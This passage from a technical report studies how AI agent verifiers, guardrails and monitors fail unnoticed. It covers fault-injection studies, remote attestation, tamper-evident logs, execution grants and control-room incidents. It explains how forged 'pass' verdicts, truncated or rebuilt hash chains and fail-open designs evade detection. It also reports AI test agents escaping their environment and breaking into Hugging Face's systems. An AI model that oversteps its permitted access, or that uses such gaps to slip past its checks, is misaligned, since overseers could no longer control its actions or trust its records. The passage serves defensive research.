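Almost all of these figures describe a verifier that is running. AgentSpec's evaluation covers effectiveness, rules written by a language model, generalisation and delay, and VIGIL's covers effectiveness, components, delay and real-world runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor. A few papers inject faults into a verifier or the services it depends on, but none crashes a verifier in a working system and measures how long its operators take to notice.

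Unlike overall accuracy, one of VIGIL's measures would clearly expose a stopped verifier. Li and colleagues define the balanced enforcement error as

½ × (share of violations missed + share of harmless runs flagged)

VIGIL's error averaged 5.4% over the three benchmarks. A verifier that has stopped has an error of 50%, whether it fails open and flags nothing or fails closed and blocks everything. The refund shop can only calculate this error if it knows which requests are violations, so in live use it would have to rely on probes.

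Benchmark tests have covered timeouts to some extent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave every solver 15 seconds. Praline, an older system they used for comparison, ran out of time on several tasks and fell back on a looser upper bound for the risk. It still caught every violation but blocked some safe actions. This is a fairly safe way to fail, because a verifier that runs out of time overestimates the risk.

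Operators can set AgenticRV to fail open or fail closed. A verdict that arrives late cannot change a decision already made. If events fail to reach a monitor, the system marks that monitor as "desynchronised" instead of relying on its outdated information, and operators could use that mark as a bypass flag. Ferrando's software tests, which check that the program follows its design, cover timeouts and late answers, and all 179 tests in the selected set passed. No monitor failed during his main experiments, so they do not show how a working agent or its operators would react to a failure.

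Ferrando also tested how monitors behave with incomplete information. An agent made eight requests to send an incident report, two of which were legitimate. With full information, the monitors decided all eight correctly. When the timing monitor no longer received the approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. When it received the approvals but not the incident numbers, it accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. At the shop, customers waiting for large refunds would soon complain if the monitor stopped receiving approvals. If it stopped receiving order numbers instead, it would accept one customer's approval for another customer's refund, and nobody would have a reason to complain.

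VIGIL has a similar weakness because it treats anything missing from its record as not having happened. If an ownership check is missing from the record, VIGIL blocks a proper refund. If the record doesn't show that an agent opened a confidential file, VIGIL doesn't apply a rule against sending messages afterwards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a defeated check in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. They ran five multi-agent applications and introduced ten kinds of fault, with 25 runs for each. In one kind, they overrode a guardrail's verdict so that it recorded "pass" for a request the guardrail should have blocked. They then gave language models the record of a single run and asked them to name the fault.

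The best model named the right fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 10% for guessing. The bypassed guardrail remained nearly impossible to identify, even when the models could compare the run with a fault-free run of the same task. The record contained a normal-looking verdict, so the only clue was that the request broke the policy. A probe would probably have revealed this fault, but a heartbeat or a count of verdicts would not.

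Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied failures in the services that an agent must use before it acts, such as a scan for sensitive data before an upload or a backup before a file change. They ran seven language models on twelve types of task. When these protective services failed, the agent went ahead without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%), compared with 9 of 247 (4%) when the faults were random. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

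In a follow-up experiment, Ma and colleagues found 68 runs in which the agent received genuine notice that a check had failed but still planned to continue without it. They then placed a gate called ARGUS at the point where the agent's action takes effect. The gate requires valid evidence that the protection is in place, whichever tools the agent used to reach that point. There were 97 violations in the 288 runs without the gate and none in the 576 runs with it.

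A gate that only blocks can leave legitimate work unfinished, so in half of the protected runs ARGUS also helped the agent find another safe route. For DeepSeek Flash, this help raised the share of tasks completed with full protection by 22 percentage points when services failed, but the benefit varied between models.

Other fault tests target an agent's tools but not its verifier. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) replaces tool results with empty or incomplete ones that still carry the usual success code. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault into an agent's tools, including timeouts and outdated information. The same methods would work on a verifier. A tester could return an empty verdict with a success code and see whether the enforcement point releases the payment, or stop the verifier during a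 run and measure how long an alarm takes to reach a person.

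## Experiments in proving that a check was run

In an ordinary log, a forged "pass" looks like a real one, which is why the overridden guardrail in the tests by Zhang and colleagues was so hard to identify. Cryptography can make forgery much harder. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program produced a result, and tamper-evident logs reveal whether someone has altered the records. But a system can still skip its verifier unless the component that carries out actions requires proof of a verdict before it acts.

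### How remote attestation works

A customer of the refund shop may want evidence that the verifier examined a message about their legal rights. The shop could send its log, but the customer would have to trust the shop, which wrote the log. With remote attestation, the customer trusts the maker of the hardware instead.

The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. One such area is called an enclave. The method also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically find two different inputs with the same one. A proof takes four steps:

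1. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware computes the program's hash, called the measurement m.
2. The program receives an input x, produces a response r and computes d = Hash(x, r). This commitment ties the proof to one input and one response.
3. The hardware's attestation service puts m and d into a document and signs it with a key that the program's owner cannot use. Certificates link the key to the hardware maker or cloud provider, such as Intel or Amazon.
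4. The customer checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and compares d with the hash of the input and response they have.

If everything matches and the hardware is sound, the published program produced that response to that input. The program has to be public so that the customer can work out what m should be. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, also describes a related chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which records what a whole computer loads as it starts.

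### The proof-of-guardrail experiment

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the problem of developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it, misconfigure it or run an altered version. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer loads the agent, so the agent's instructions can stay secret.

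They tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The agent and the wrapper ran in an Amazon Nitro Enclave, but the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. This confirms that the software works as designed, but the result was nearly certain in advance because each change alters a hash or invalidates the signature. The researchers did not test a guardrail that crashed or timed out.

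The encryption and network relays that the enclave needs made every step slower:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the response (Llama Guard test) | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the response (Loki test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. If the steps run one after another, a response checked by Llama Guard takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Times varied widely between questions, so the percentages are approximate.

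The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. It needed the larger server mainly because an enclave must hold all of the guardrail's software in memory, including an operating system. For the refund shop, the larger server would still cost only $4.61 a day, or about 0.05 cents per decision.

### What a valid proof leaves open

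Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof that a guardrail ran as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe examples it missed could all have carried valid proofs that it ran. Its F1 score for unsafe content, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.56.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also look for harmful responses it misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice, since few users could judge a guardrail from its code.

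The agent is another weak point because the developer loads it after the hardware has measured the wrapper. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers therefore recommend accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

Several faults from the first section could also pass verification. An attestation identifies the program that ran, but not which path it took through its code. If the wrapper were fail-open and Llama Guard returned no verdict, the unchecked response would still get a valid attestation. A designer could reduce this problem by including the verdict in the commitment. Attestation would also have missed the 67 empty safety checks if the published program had included their faulty settings, because the hashes would have matched.

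Llama Guard, like GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service. The published wrapper code specifies which service it calls, but the attestation does not prove which model answered. *AI Identity* describes a complementary method, SVIP, that aims to prove that a specific model produced a specific output.

Proofs can reveal a stopped verifier only if someone expects one with every response. The main design creates a fresh attestation for each input, so a missing one would be a warning sign. But in a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent supplied proofs only when a user asked or when it judged a question important enough, so most responses would have had no proof even if everything was working. These proofs also covered the response but not the question, so a proof for "No, that is too risky" would fit any question with that answer.

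### Tamper-evident logs

To check a whole day's decisions, operators can use a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. This is called a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, also numbers its entries. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

hᵢ = Hash(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Suppose someone at the refund shop deletes entry 4,712, which records a refund to the wrong account. The numbers then jump from 4,711 to 4,713, and entry 4,713 refers to a previous hash that is no longer in the log. If that person renumbers the later entries, their hashes no longer match their contents. The software recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, stating whether it is a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash or an altered entry.

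In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover the decisions and only fingerprints of the customer data, so operators can delete old encrypted data without breaking the hash chain.

Someone with full control of the log can delete an entry and recompute every later hash, which produces a valid chain. To detect this, operators must keep a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot change it. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens genetic designs for biosecurity risks, points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log that someone cut off at noon therefore looks like a complete log with no entries after noon, unless operators have separately stored the latest hash and the number of entries.

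A verifier crash at noon is harder to detect. The log ends at noon, but its chain is unbroken, and the stored hash and entry count match because nobody has removed any entries. The log will pass every test even if the shop keeps paying refunds unchecked all afternoon.

### Integrity and completeness

The crashed verifier's log has integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its records, but it lacks completeness, because some decisions have no record. Developers of tamper-evident logs usually promise only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

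Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the difference with an invented case. A firm's agent has a signed log of three external emails with attachments, and every signature and hash is correct. But the firm's mail gateway lists four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Without further records, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the firm's approval policy.

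Zhao also proves that no examination of the signed log can solve this problem. The proof compares two possible histories, which for the refund shop could be a month in which every refund had a verdict and the same month with one more refund that went out unchecked and unrecorded. The shop's log and its signatures are the same in both, so an auditor who reads only that log cannot tell them apart. The auditor needs a record that the shop does not write, such as the bank's list of payments, which count matching also uses.

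A claim of full coverage is easier to disprove than to support. One unchecked refund disproves "the verifier checked every refund in March", provided the verdict log is complete for the relevant period. To support the claim, an auditor needs records that would have revealed any unchecked refund.

Few agents have such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness (the software that drives the agent) wrote the record. The researchers then gave such records to language models and a panel of people. These readers could name the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made.

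According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications in the same study, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. A hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, even a false entry.

The records obtained from an outside log may also be incomplete, because its operator may not hand over all of them. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for agents' actions, describes a case in which an operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten pass every cryptographic check. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that a single dishonest operator cannot hide a receipt.

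### Refusing to act without a verdict

Most of these methods find a missing check after the action. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which no action can take effect until its log entry exists, so the log is complete "by construction". Telling an agent to log its own actions is not enough, because a faulty agent could act without logging. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, similarly requires an authorisation decision before every external effect. Its log contains only those decisions, so an auditor would need another record to find an action that bypassed the system.

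The component that acts also has to check that the verdict is recent and belongs to the right action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs signed statements from an automated test system, a code review and a security scan before it can release new software. A central hub blocks the release if any statement is missing, has expired or belongs to a different request. If the security scanner stops, releases stop too. Without an expiry time, an old statement might still be accepted long after the scanner had failed.

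### A refund with an execution grant

The execution-grant specification by Wu and colleagues sets out this process in detail, with a money transfer as its main example. At the refund shop, suppose a customer paid £80 from account 4 and returned goods worth £60. The refund would go through six steps:

1. The order system records what the shop has authorised: a refund of up to £80, to account 4, within the next five minutes.
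2. The agent proposes one exact refund, £60 to account 4, and leaves no detail open.
3. The verifier applies a root policy (money goes back to the account that paid) and an operational policy (refunds above a set limit need approval). The operational policy can add restrictions but cannot weaken the root policy. Every fact that the policies require needs valid evidence, and the verifier denies the refund if any of it is missing, expired, unknown or contradictory.
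4. If the verdict is "allow", the system creates a release contract that ties the verdict to hashes of the refund and the evidence, and to the versions of both policies. The contract alone does not permit a payment.
5. A separate issuer checks the contract and creates a grant, which permits this one payment.
6. The payment service confirms that the grant is unused and unexpired, that it matches the refund, and that the policies and evidence have not changed. It then pays and marks the grant as used, in a single uninterrupted step.

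If the agent changes the receiving account after the verdict, the refund no longer matches its hash and the payment service rejects it. The specification can also prevent the problem in the previous section, where two simultaneous £60 refunds on one order together exceeded a £100 limit. Each grant records the facts behind the verdict, which here should include the total refunded so far. The first payment changes that total, so the second grant becomes invalid and the verifier must check that refund again.

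Suppose the verifier crashes at 2 p.m. and stops issuing grants. Refunds it had already approved, about 35 at most, can still go out for five minutes, and then payments stop. The shop pays no unchecked refunds. If staff need 30 minutes to restart the verifier, about 210 refunds will be waiting.

This design also handles some mismatches between rules and data. If another system renames the amount field, the proposal is incomplete and the verifier denies it, whereas the simple rule in the first section let it through. But under the specification, an empty operational policy permits everything, so if someone accidentally deleted the operational rules, the system would keep issuing valid grants and only the root policy would still restrict refunds. Grants also don't restrict a nightly job that has its own bank credentials.

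Wu and colleagues tested a small Python program for one type of transfer. All 34 test decisions and all 15 checks of how grants change over time gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it received one request to use a grant and another to revoke it at the same time, and every trial ended in a valid outcome.

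These tests show that software can carry out the specification, but the test system was much simpler than a real payment system. The program kept its grants in one computer's memory, where a single lock could order the requests. A shop and an outside bank would find it harder to update the grant and the account in one step. The researchers wrote both the program that makes decisions and the program that checks them, and the two share some code. During development, the programs disagreed about whether a transfer with an empty target was malformed or merely unauthorised, until the researchers made both follow the same definition.

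### A hardware-rooted design tested as a model

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes running the verifier in a trusted execution environment and applying its rules while a language model is still writing. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each picked according to its probability, and the verifier would set the probability of any forbidden token to zero. In the main example, a regulator halves the maximum dose of a children's cancer drug, after which the model cannot write a dose above the new limit. The system would renew its attestation every 60 seconds and block all actions if renewal failed.

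Sharma tested only a mathematical model of this design, using model checking, the method that Dennis's group used for ETHAN. The test covered 324 distinct states of a single agent with three possible actions: a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case for a person to decide. The agent never received permission for the unsafe dose. This is evidence that the decision logic is consistent within a very small model, which left out simultaneous actions by several agents and realistic conflicts between policy updates.

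The paper reports no measurements on real hardware. Its delay of less than a millisecond is a target, and the tests that could confirm it are future work. The paper is also unclear about where the step that blocks doses runs. One passage puts it in the main processor's protected memory, and another on the graphics processor, which the architecture diagram labels as untrusted. If the step ran on the graphics processor, attestation of the protected memory would not cover it.

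Sharma also calculates how many actions 5,000 medical agents would take under an outdated policy. They would take 168 million if an update takes 14 days, and about 8,194 if it takes at most 59 seconds. This is a reduction by a factor of about 20,000, or a little over four orders of magnitude, rather than the five the paper reports. Both figures depend on assumed delays and count every recommendation, whether or not it would break the new policy.

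Even a working version could enforce only the rules it was given. Sharma acknowledges that a dose within the permitted range could still be harmful when combined with another drug. The system would allow the dose and sign a record showing full compliance.

### Keys, outages and trust in the hardware

Anyone who can sign verdicts can authorise refunds, so the signing keys need as much protection as the bank credentials. Sharma's design keeps the keys for signing policies in separate hardware outside the enclave. An intruder who took over the verifier could then stop it from enforcing the rules but could not issue new ones. The shop would also have to replace keys before they expired, or the payment service would start rejecting genuine verdicts.

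Refusing to act without proof makes outages more frequent. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a gateway denies an action if it cannot reach the log where it records its evidence, so a fault in the log stops the agent. Suppose a refund needs the verifier, the grant issuer and the log, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If their failures are independent, refunds are unavailable for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if they needed only the verifier.

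Sharma notes that an attacker who can keep the network down can halt every agent in the affected area, and recommends backup routes to the attestation service.

The hardware maker is the one party that everyone still has to trust. Jin and colleagues assume that Amazon's system measures programs correctly and protects its signing keys. Such assumptions can fail. StackWarp, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2026 in several generations of AMD processors, lets an attacker interfere with a program inside the protected area, so a verifier could have the right measurement when it starts and still behave differently afterwards. Operators need to install AMD's firmware updates to fix the flaw.

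Cost estimates differ widely because they use different baselines. Sharma estimates that protected cloud servers cost 10–20% more than ordinary servers of equal power, while the 18.5-fold increase in the proof-of-guardrail study comes mostly from replacing a very small server with a larger one. A company that already runs its verifier on a large server would probably pay an extra cost closer to Sharma's figure.

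## Case reports from power grids and nuclear plants

Investigators of failures in power grids and nuclear plants have reconstructed, sometimes to the minute, how long people took to notice that a working system had lost its check. None of the experiments described so far measured this delay. Most of the investigators' cases concern alarm systems, which warn operators but block nothing, though a few concern automatic safety systems, which are more like a verifier.

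### FirstEnergy's alarm processor

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in northeastern Ohio, where the electricity company FirstEnergy monitored its grid from a control room. A program called the alarm processor alerted the operators when, for example, a power line switched off. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the council that oversaw the reliability of the North American grid, gives this sequence:

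- **14:14.** The alarm processor got stuck in an endless loop, and new alarms stopped appearing.
- **14:54.** A second control-room server failed. The computer support staff noticed this and restarted the servers, but did not realise that the alarms had already stopped 40 minutes earlier.
- **15:05.** The first of three high-voltage lines touched a tree and switched off, without an alarm.
- **15:08.** By this time, a full test of the restarted servers would have revealed that the alarm processor was still not working. Nobody ran one.
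- **After 15:44.** The operators began to suspect that they had lost their alarms.
- **16:05.** A fourth line, Sammis-Star, switched off. From then on, the spreading failures would have been difficult or impossible to stop.

FirstEnergy had no periodic diagnostic that reported the state of the alarm processor, so the support staff had no direct sign that the alarms had stopped, even when the servers failed. The staff also had no procedure for telling the operators about a loss of alarms, and did not tell them that the servers had failed.

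Meanwhile, neighbouring systems and MISO, the regional coordinator, were accurately warning the operators that conditions were worsening. The operators had little reason to believe these warnings while their own screens showed no new alarms for the line failures. NERC concluded that they would have been more receptive if they had known that the alarm system had failed.

MISO should have provided an independent check, but its tools were not working properly. Its program for predicting overloads could run only after another program had calculated the current state of the grid, and line failures elsewhere had made that calculation unreliable. Another MISO tool was running, but it used outage data that nobody was required to update in real time. With correct data, it would have identified a potential overload by 15:10.

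NERC listed FirstEnergy's lack of any way to detect the alarm processor's failure as a cause of the blackout, but not the failure itself. It also listed several other decisions and omissions as causes, and judged that removing any one of them could have prevented the blackout. But a warning would have helped only if the operators had then acted on it, for example by trying to reconnect the first line. Overgrown trees were another listed cause, and if FirstEnergy had trimmed them, the alarm failure might have done no harm.

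### The frozen alarm panel at Salem

Nuclear control rooms have annunciators, which are labelled windows that light up, usually with a sound, when something is abnormal. On 13 December 1992, the overhead annunciators at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey stopped updating while the reactor was at full power.

*Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993), a notice from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), attributes this to a mistyped command. An operator was trying to get status data from a workstation, but a switch in the wrong position sent the commands to a high-priority data link. On that link, the mistyped characters happened to form a valid command that required further input. The alarm computer suspended its other links, including the one to the windows, while it waited for input that it never received.

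The alarm windows did not change, so the panel looked as if nothing in the plant had changed. An early NRC notice, *Augmented Inspection Team Dispatched to Salem Unit 2* (1992), gives the duration as 101 minutes, from 7:45 to 9:26 p.m., while the regulator's later documents give about 90. An operator eventually noticed that a printer had recorded an alarm while the matching window stayed dark. Restarting the computer solved the problem in less than three minutes.

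An inspection team from the NRC (1993) found that the system did not indicate that it had failed and that nobody had trained the operators to check it routinely. The team was less certain about the cause than the regulator was in its later notice. The inspectors considered wrong keystrokes the most likely explanation but could not establish who had made them or whether they were deliberate.

Salem's emergency plan called for an alert if the annunciators were out for 15 minutes. The plant did not declare one because its staff had fixed the fault within three minutes of discovering it, and they had been trained to count from discovery. If the refund shop counted outages this way, it would record a three-minute outage after about 700 unchecked decisions.

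Salem Unit 1 had received an identical alarm system in 1992. Laka Foundation's *Salem Unit 1 Loss of Control Room Annunciators* reports that the unit's annunciators stopped responding in October 1995, when the reactor was shut down for refuelling. The operators restored them within an hour.

### The lamp tests at Callaway

Two months before the Salem event, the Callaway plant in Missouri lost all its annunciators while the crew believed that about half were working. The NRC's *Callaway Loss of Annunciators Event* (1992) describes how technicians replacing a faulty power supply caused a short circuit at 1:00 a.m. on 17 October. Fuses blew in all four power supplies for the alarm contacts, and about 360 of the 683 windows lit up.

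Both lit and dark alarm windows could have failed, but the crew assumed that the dark ones still worked. The repair instructions included a warning that losing all four power supplies required an emergency alert, but the technicians did not clearly tell the operators what had happened. The shift supervisor knew that some fuses had blown but did not ask which ones.

By 1:56 a.m. the technicians had replaced the four fuses. The crew ran lamp tests on all the panels, which showed that the lamps could light but not that a fault in the plant would light them. The crew took the tests as proof that the alarms were working, and the supervisor signed off the repair. But 163 alarm windows were still out of service, and the crew knew of problems with only five.

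Technicians found five more blown fuses that afternoon and finished restoring the system in the evening. Nobody at the plant realised that all the alarms had been out overnight until engineers reviewed the operating data on 19 October, nearly 60 hours after the short circuit.

### Automatic safety systems

Maine Yankee had a diverse scram system, a backup for shutting down the reactor that used different equipment from the main protection system. The backup cut power to the control rods if at least two of four sensors measured excessive pressure. On 13 March 1993, trouble lights began flashing on the plant's digital control system, and a technician restarted a processor to clear them. The next day, a plant engineer determined that the backup had been inoperable since the restart. The plant had it working again by 16 March.

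An NRC inspector later examined the design (NRC, 1994). The processor had a watchdog timer, which detects a program that has stopped responding, and each module had a green lamp to show it was working and a red one to show it had failed. But the system had to switch a relay on to shut the reactor down, so an inoperable system would not shut it down, like a fail-open verifier. A software test covered all the external switches and relays, but the designers meant it to be run only when the reactor was shut down.

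The inspector found no violations and judged the error detection adequate, although it had not stopped a technician from unknowingly disabling the system. The NRC notice attributed the event to inadequate training and maintenance controls.

The notice also describes a much longer failure at Indian Point 3 in New York. One of the plant's safety systems was meant to start cooling-water pumps if the reactor failed to shut down in an emergency. On 8 July 1992, a technician from the manufacturer reinstalled the system's hard drive with an unapproved copy of the software, then altered the program and put a 40-second delay in the wrong place. Under certain conditions, the pumps would no longer have started automatically. Nobody adequately retested the system, and the fault remained until a routine six-monthly test on 31 December.

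This fault lasted nearly the whole interval between tests, rather than the half that the formula λT/2 assumes, because a maintenance mistake introduced it near the start of the interval. If half of all silent failures began this way, the average failure would last three quarters of the interval. Testing after every change would catch such faults without more routine testing.

Such a test found a fault at the FitzPatrick plant, also in New York, in November 1991. Staff had replaced faulty circuit cards in a temperature monitor meant to ignore any sensor reading more than 100% away from the average. The test showed that one module would ignore readings just 10% away. If one area had overheated, the monitor might have discarded the readings that showed it.

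A safety system can also make the right decision without anything carrying it out, like the first section's example of a "block" verdict that nothing enforces. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* reports that low water triggered a shutdown signal at Salem Unit 1 on 25 February 1983, but both breakers that should have shut the reactor down failed to open. Operators shut it down manually 25 seconds later. Investigators then discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier without the operators knowing.

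### Signals that would have shown the failures sooner

The table covers the five cases with the clearest record of how people discovered the failure.

| Case | What stopped | What still looked normal | Who noticed, and after how long | Signal that would have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Alarm processor | Screens without new alarms | Operators, more than 90 minutes | Always-firing alarm, or an alert after an unusually long silence |
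| Salem 2, 1992 | Updates to the alarm windows | Windows frozen in their last state | An operator, 90 to 101 minutes | Automatic comparison of the printer and the windows |
| Callaway, 1992 | All annunciators | Dark windows | Engineers reviewing data, nearly 60 hours | Test from the alarm contacts to the windows |
| Indian Point 3, 1992 | Automatic pump start under some conditions | System running again after maintenance | Staff running a routine test, nearly six months | Full logic test after the software change |
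| Maine Yankee, 1993 | Backup shutdown system | A standby system that was idle, as usual | A plant engineer, one day | Functional test after the restart |

FirstEnergy's operators could in principle have detected the failure from the lack of alarms. NERC notes that on a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have appeared during the 90 minutes before the operators became suspicious. If the usual number was 40 and alarms occurred independently, the reasoning used for the block-rate test implies that a silence of about 28 minutes would occur by chance once a year. An automatic alert set to that length would have gone off at about 14:42, some 23 minutes before the first line failed. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, so a practical threshold would have to be longer. An always-firing alarm would have revealed the failure sooner.

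A backup shutdown system may never have to act in the life of a plant, so silence from the one at Maine Yankee would not have shown whether it worked. Only a test could have done so. The Callaway case shows that the test must also start where real alarms start, as with probes of the refund verifier.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports are good evidence of how a check can stop and how long a particular failure went unnoticed, but not of how often checks stop, because investigators usually study failures that caused harm or alarmed a regulator.

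In *Loss of Annunciator and Computer System Events*, a study for the nuclear regulator, Ibarra (1993) searched several databases and found 110 substantial losses of annunciators or related computers at US reactors between January 1985 and March 1993. That is about 0.14 per reactor per year, or one every seven years. Only 20 of the 110 were in the formal event reports that plants file with the regulator, so a search of those reports alone would have missed more than four fifths. The true number is probably higher, since a loss that nobody noticed would not be in any database.

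Average detection times also leave out every failure that nobody discovered. In the cases where Ibarra could establish the duration, annunciators were out for an average of about two hours.

### Comparing control rooms with AI verifiers

The comparison is strongest for how checks stop. A refund verifier could also stop because its program is stuck in a loop on a running server, because someone loaded an unapproved version during maintenance, or because a repair was not fully tested. None of these faults depends on what the software controls.

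The consequences differ much more. Ibarra estimated how much a loss of annunciators adds to the risk of damaging a reactor's core. An average reactor had about two emergency shutdowns a year, each with a 3-in-10-million chance of core damage. In 800 reactor-years, four shutdowns coincided with a loss of annunciators. If A is the factor by which missing alarms raise the chance of core damage, the extra risk equals the ordinary risk from shutdowns when

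2 × (3 × 10⁻⁷) = (4/800) × (3 × 10⁻⁷) × A

which gives A = 400. Operators without alarms would therefore have to be 400 times as likely to damage the core before the extra risk matched the ordinary one. The risk is small partly because operators have hundreds of other indicators and many safety functions are automatic. The calculation leaves out reactors that are already shut down, where staff often bypass those automatic functions. More than half of the annunciator losses happened at shutdown or low power.

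The refund shop has no comparable second layer. If its verifier fails open for 90 minutes, about three wrongful refunds go out, and the bank has no reason to stop them.

However, AI verifiers are easier to test. Maine Yankee's test had to wait for a shutdown, whereas the shop can probe its verifier at any time without interrupting its business. But one failed test is weaker evidence of a fault in a verifier that uses a language model to judge than in a system that only compares a pressure reading with a limit.

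## Records from deployed AI systems whose checks were not running

Public records of AI systems that ran without a working check are fewer and less detailed than the investigations of control rooms. Three are detailed enough to show who noticed the problem and when. They concern a series of internal tests at OpenAI, a Microsoft office assistant and Facebook's ranking system. Outsiders helped make all three public, so similar failures that stayed inside a company are probably missing from the public record.

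### OpenAI's cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI had left out the production classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. This was an authorised bypass, as defined in the first section.

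OpenAI had a second kind of check, chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But the company had used it mainly on internal coding and much less on research workloads such as these tests.

The company's general security monitoring did raise alarms. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity tests, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found unauthorised changes to it and took it offline. The tests resumed two days later.

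The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI, as a customer, asked it the next day whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI's staff did not stop the tests until after another alert on 19 July. They began stopping them about five and a half hours after that alert, and 22 days after the one in June. The next day they found evidence that their own agents were responsible for the attack.

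Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The three news reports take most of their dates from OpenAI, so they don't independently confirm its account. But OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on, and it acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

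OpenAI also claims that its present chain-of-thought monitor would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what the agents had done, and a known incident is easier to detect than a new one. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, and that rate would affect how seriously staff took a page. Staff might not have prevented the breach even if paged, since those who investigated the June alert let the run continue.

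The evidence about another missing check is slightly more direct. In OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a second model can review risky tool calls before they run. When OpenAI applied this reviewer to recorded runs from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and they did not measure what would have happened after the actions were flagged.

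OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its response to alerts:

- It is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model can use tools.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.
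- It is adding automated probers, which regularly test whether its controls are working.

In June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. The new rule about pausing applies the fail-closed principle to people, so uncertainty is now enough reason to stop.

OpenAI's 30-minute notification goal has the same weakness as the 15-minute limit at the Salem nuclear plant, which staff counted from the moment they discovered a fault. The 30 minutes start when the monitor finds something, so they never start if the monitor has stopped. Of the four changes, only the probers could reveal a stopped monitor.

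### Confidential emails in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that tells Copilot not to process anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some labelled emails anyway. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue" that affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders appear to have stayed protected.

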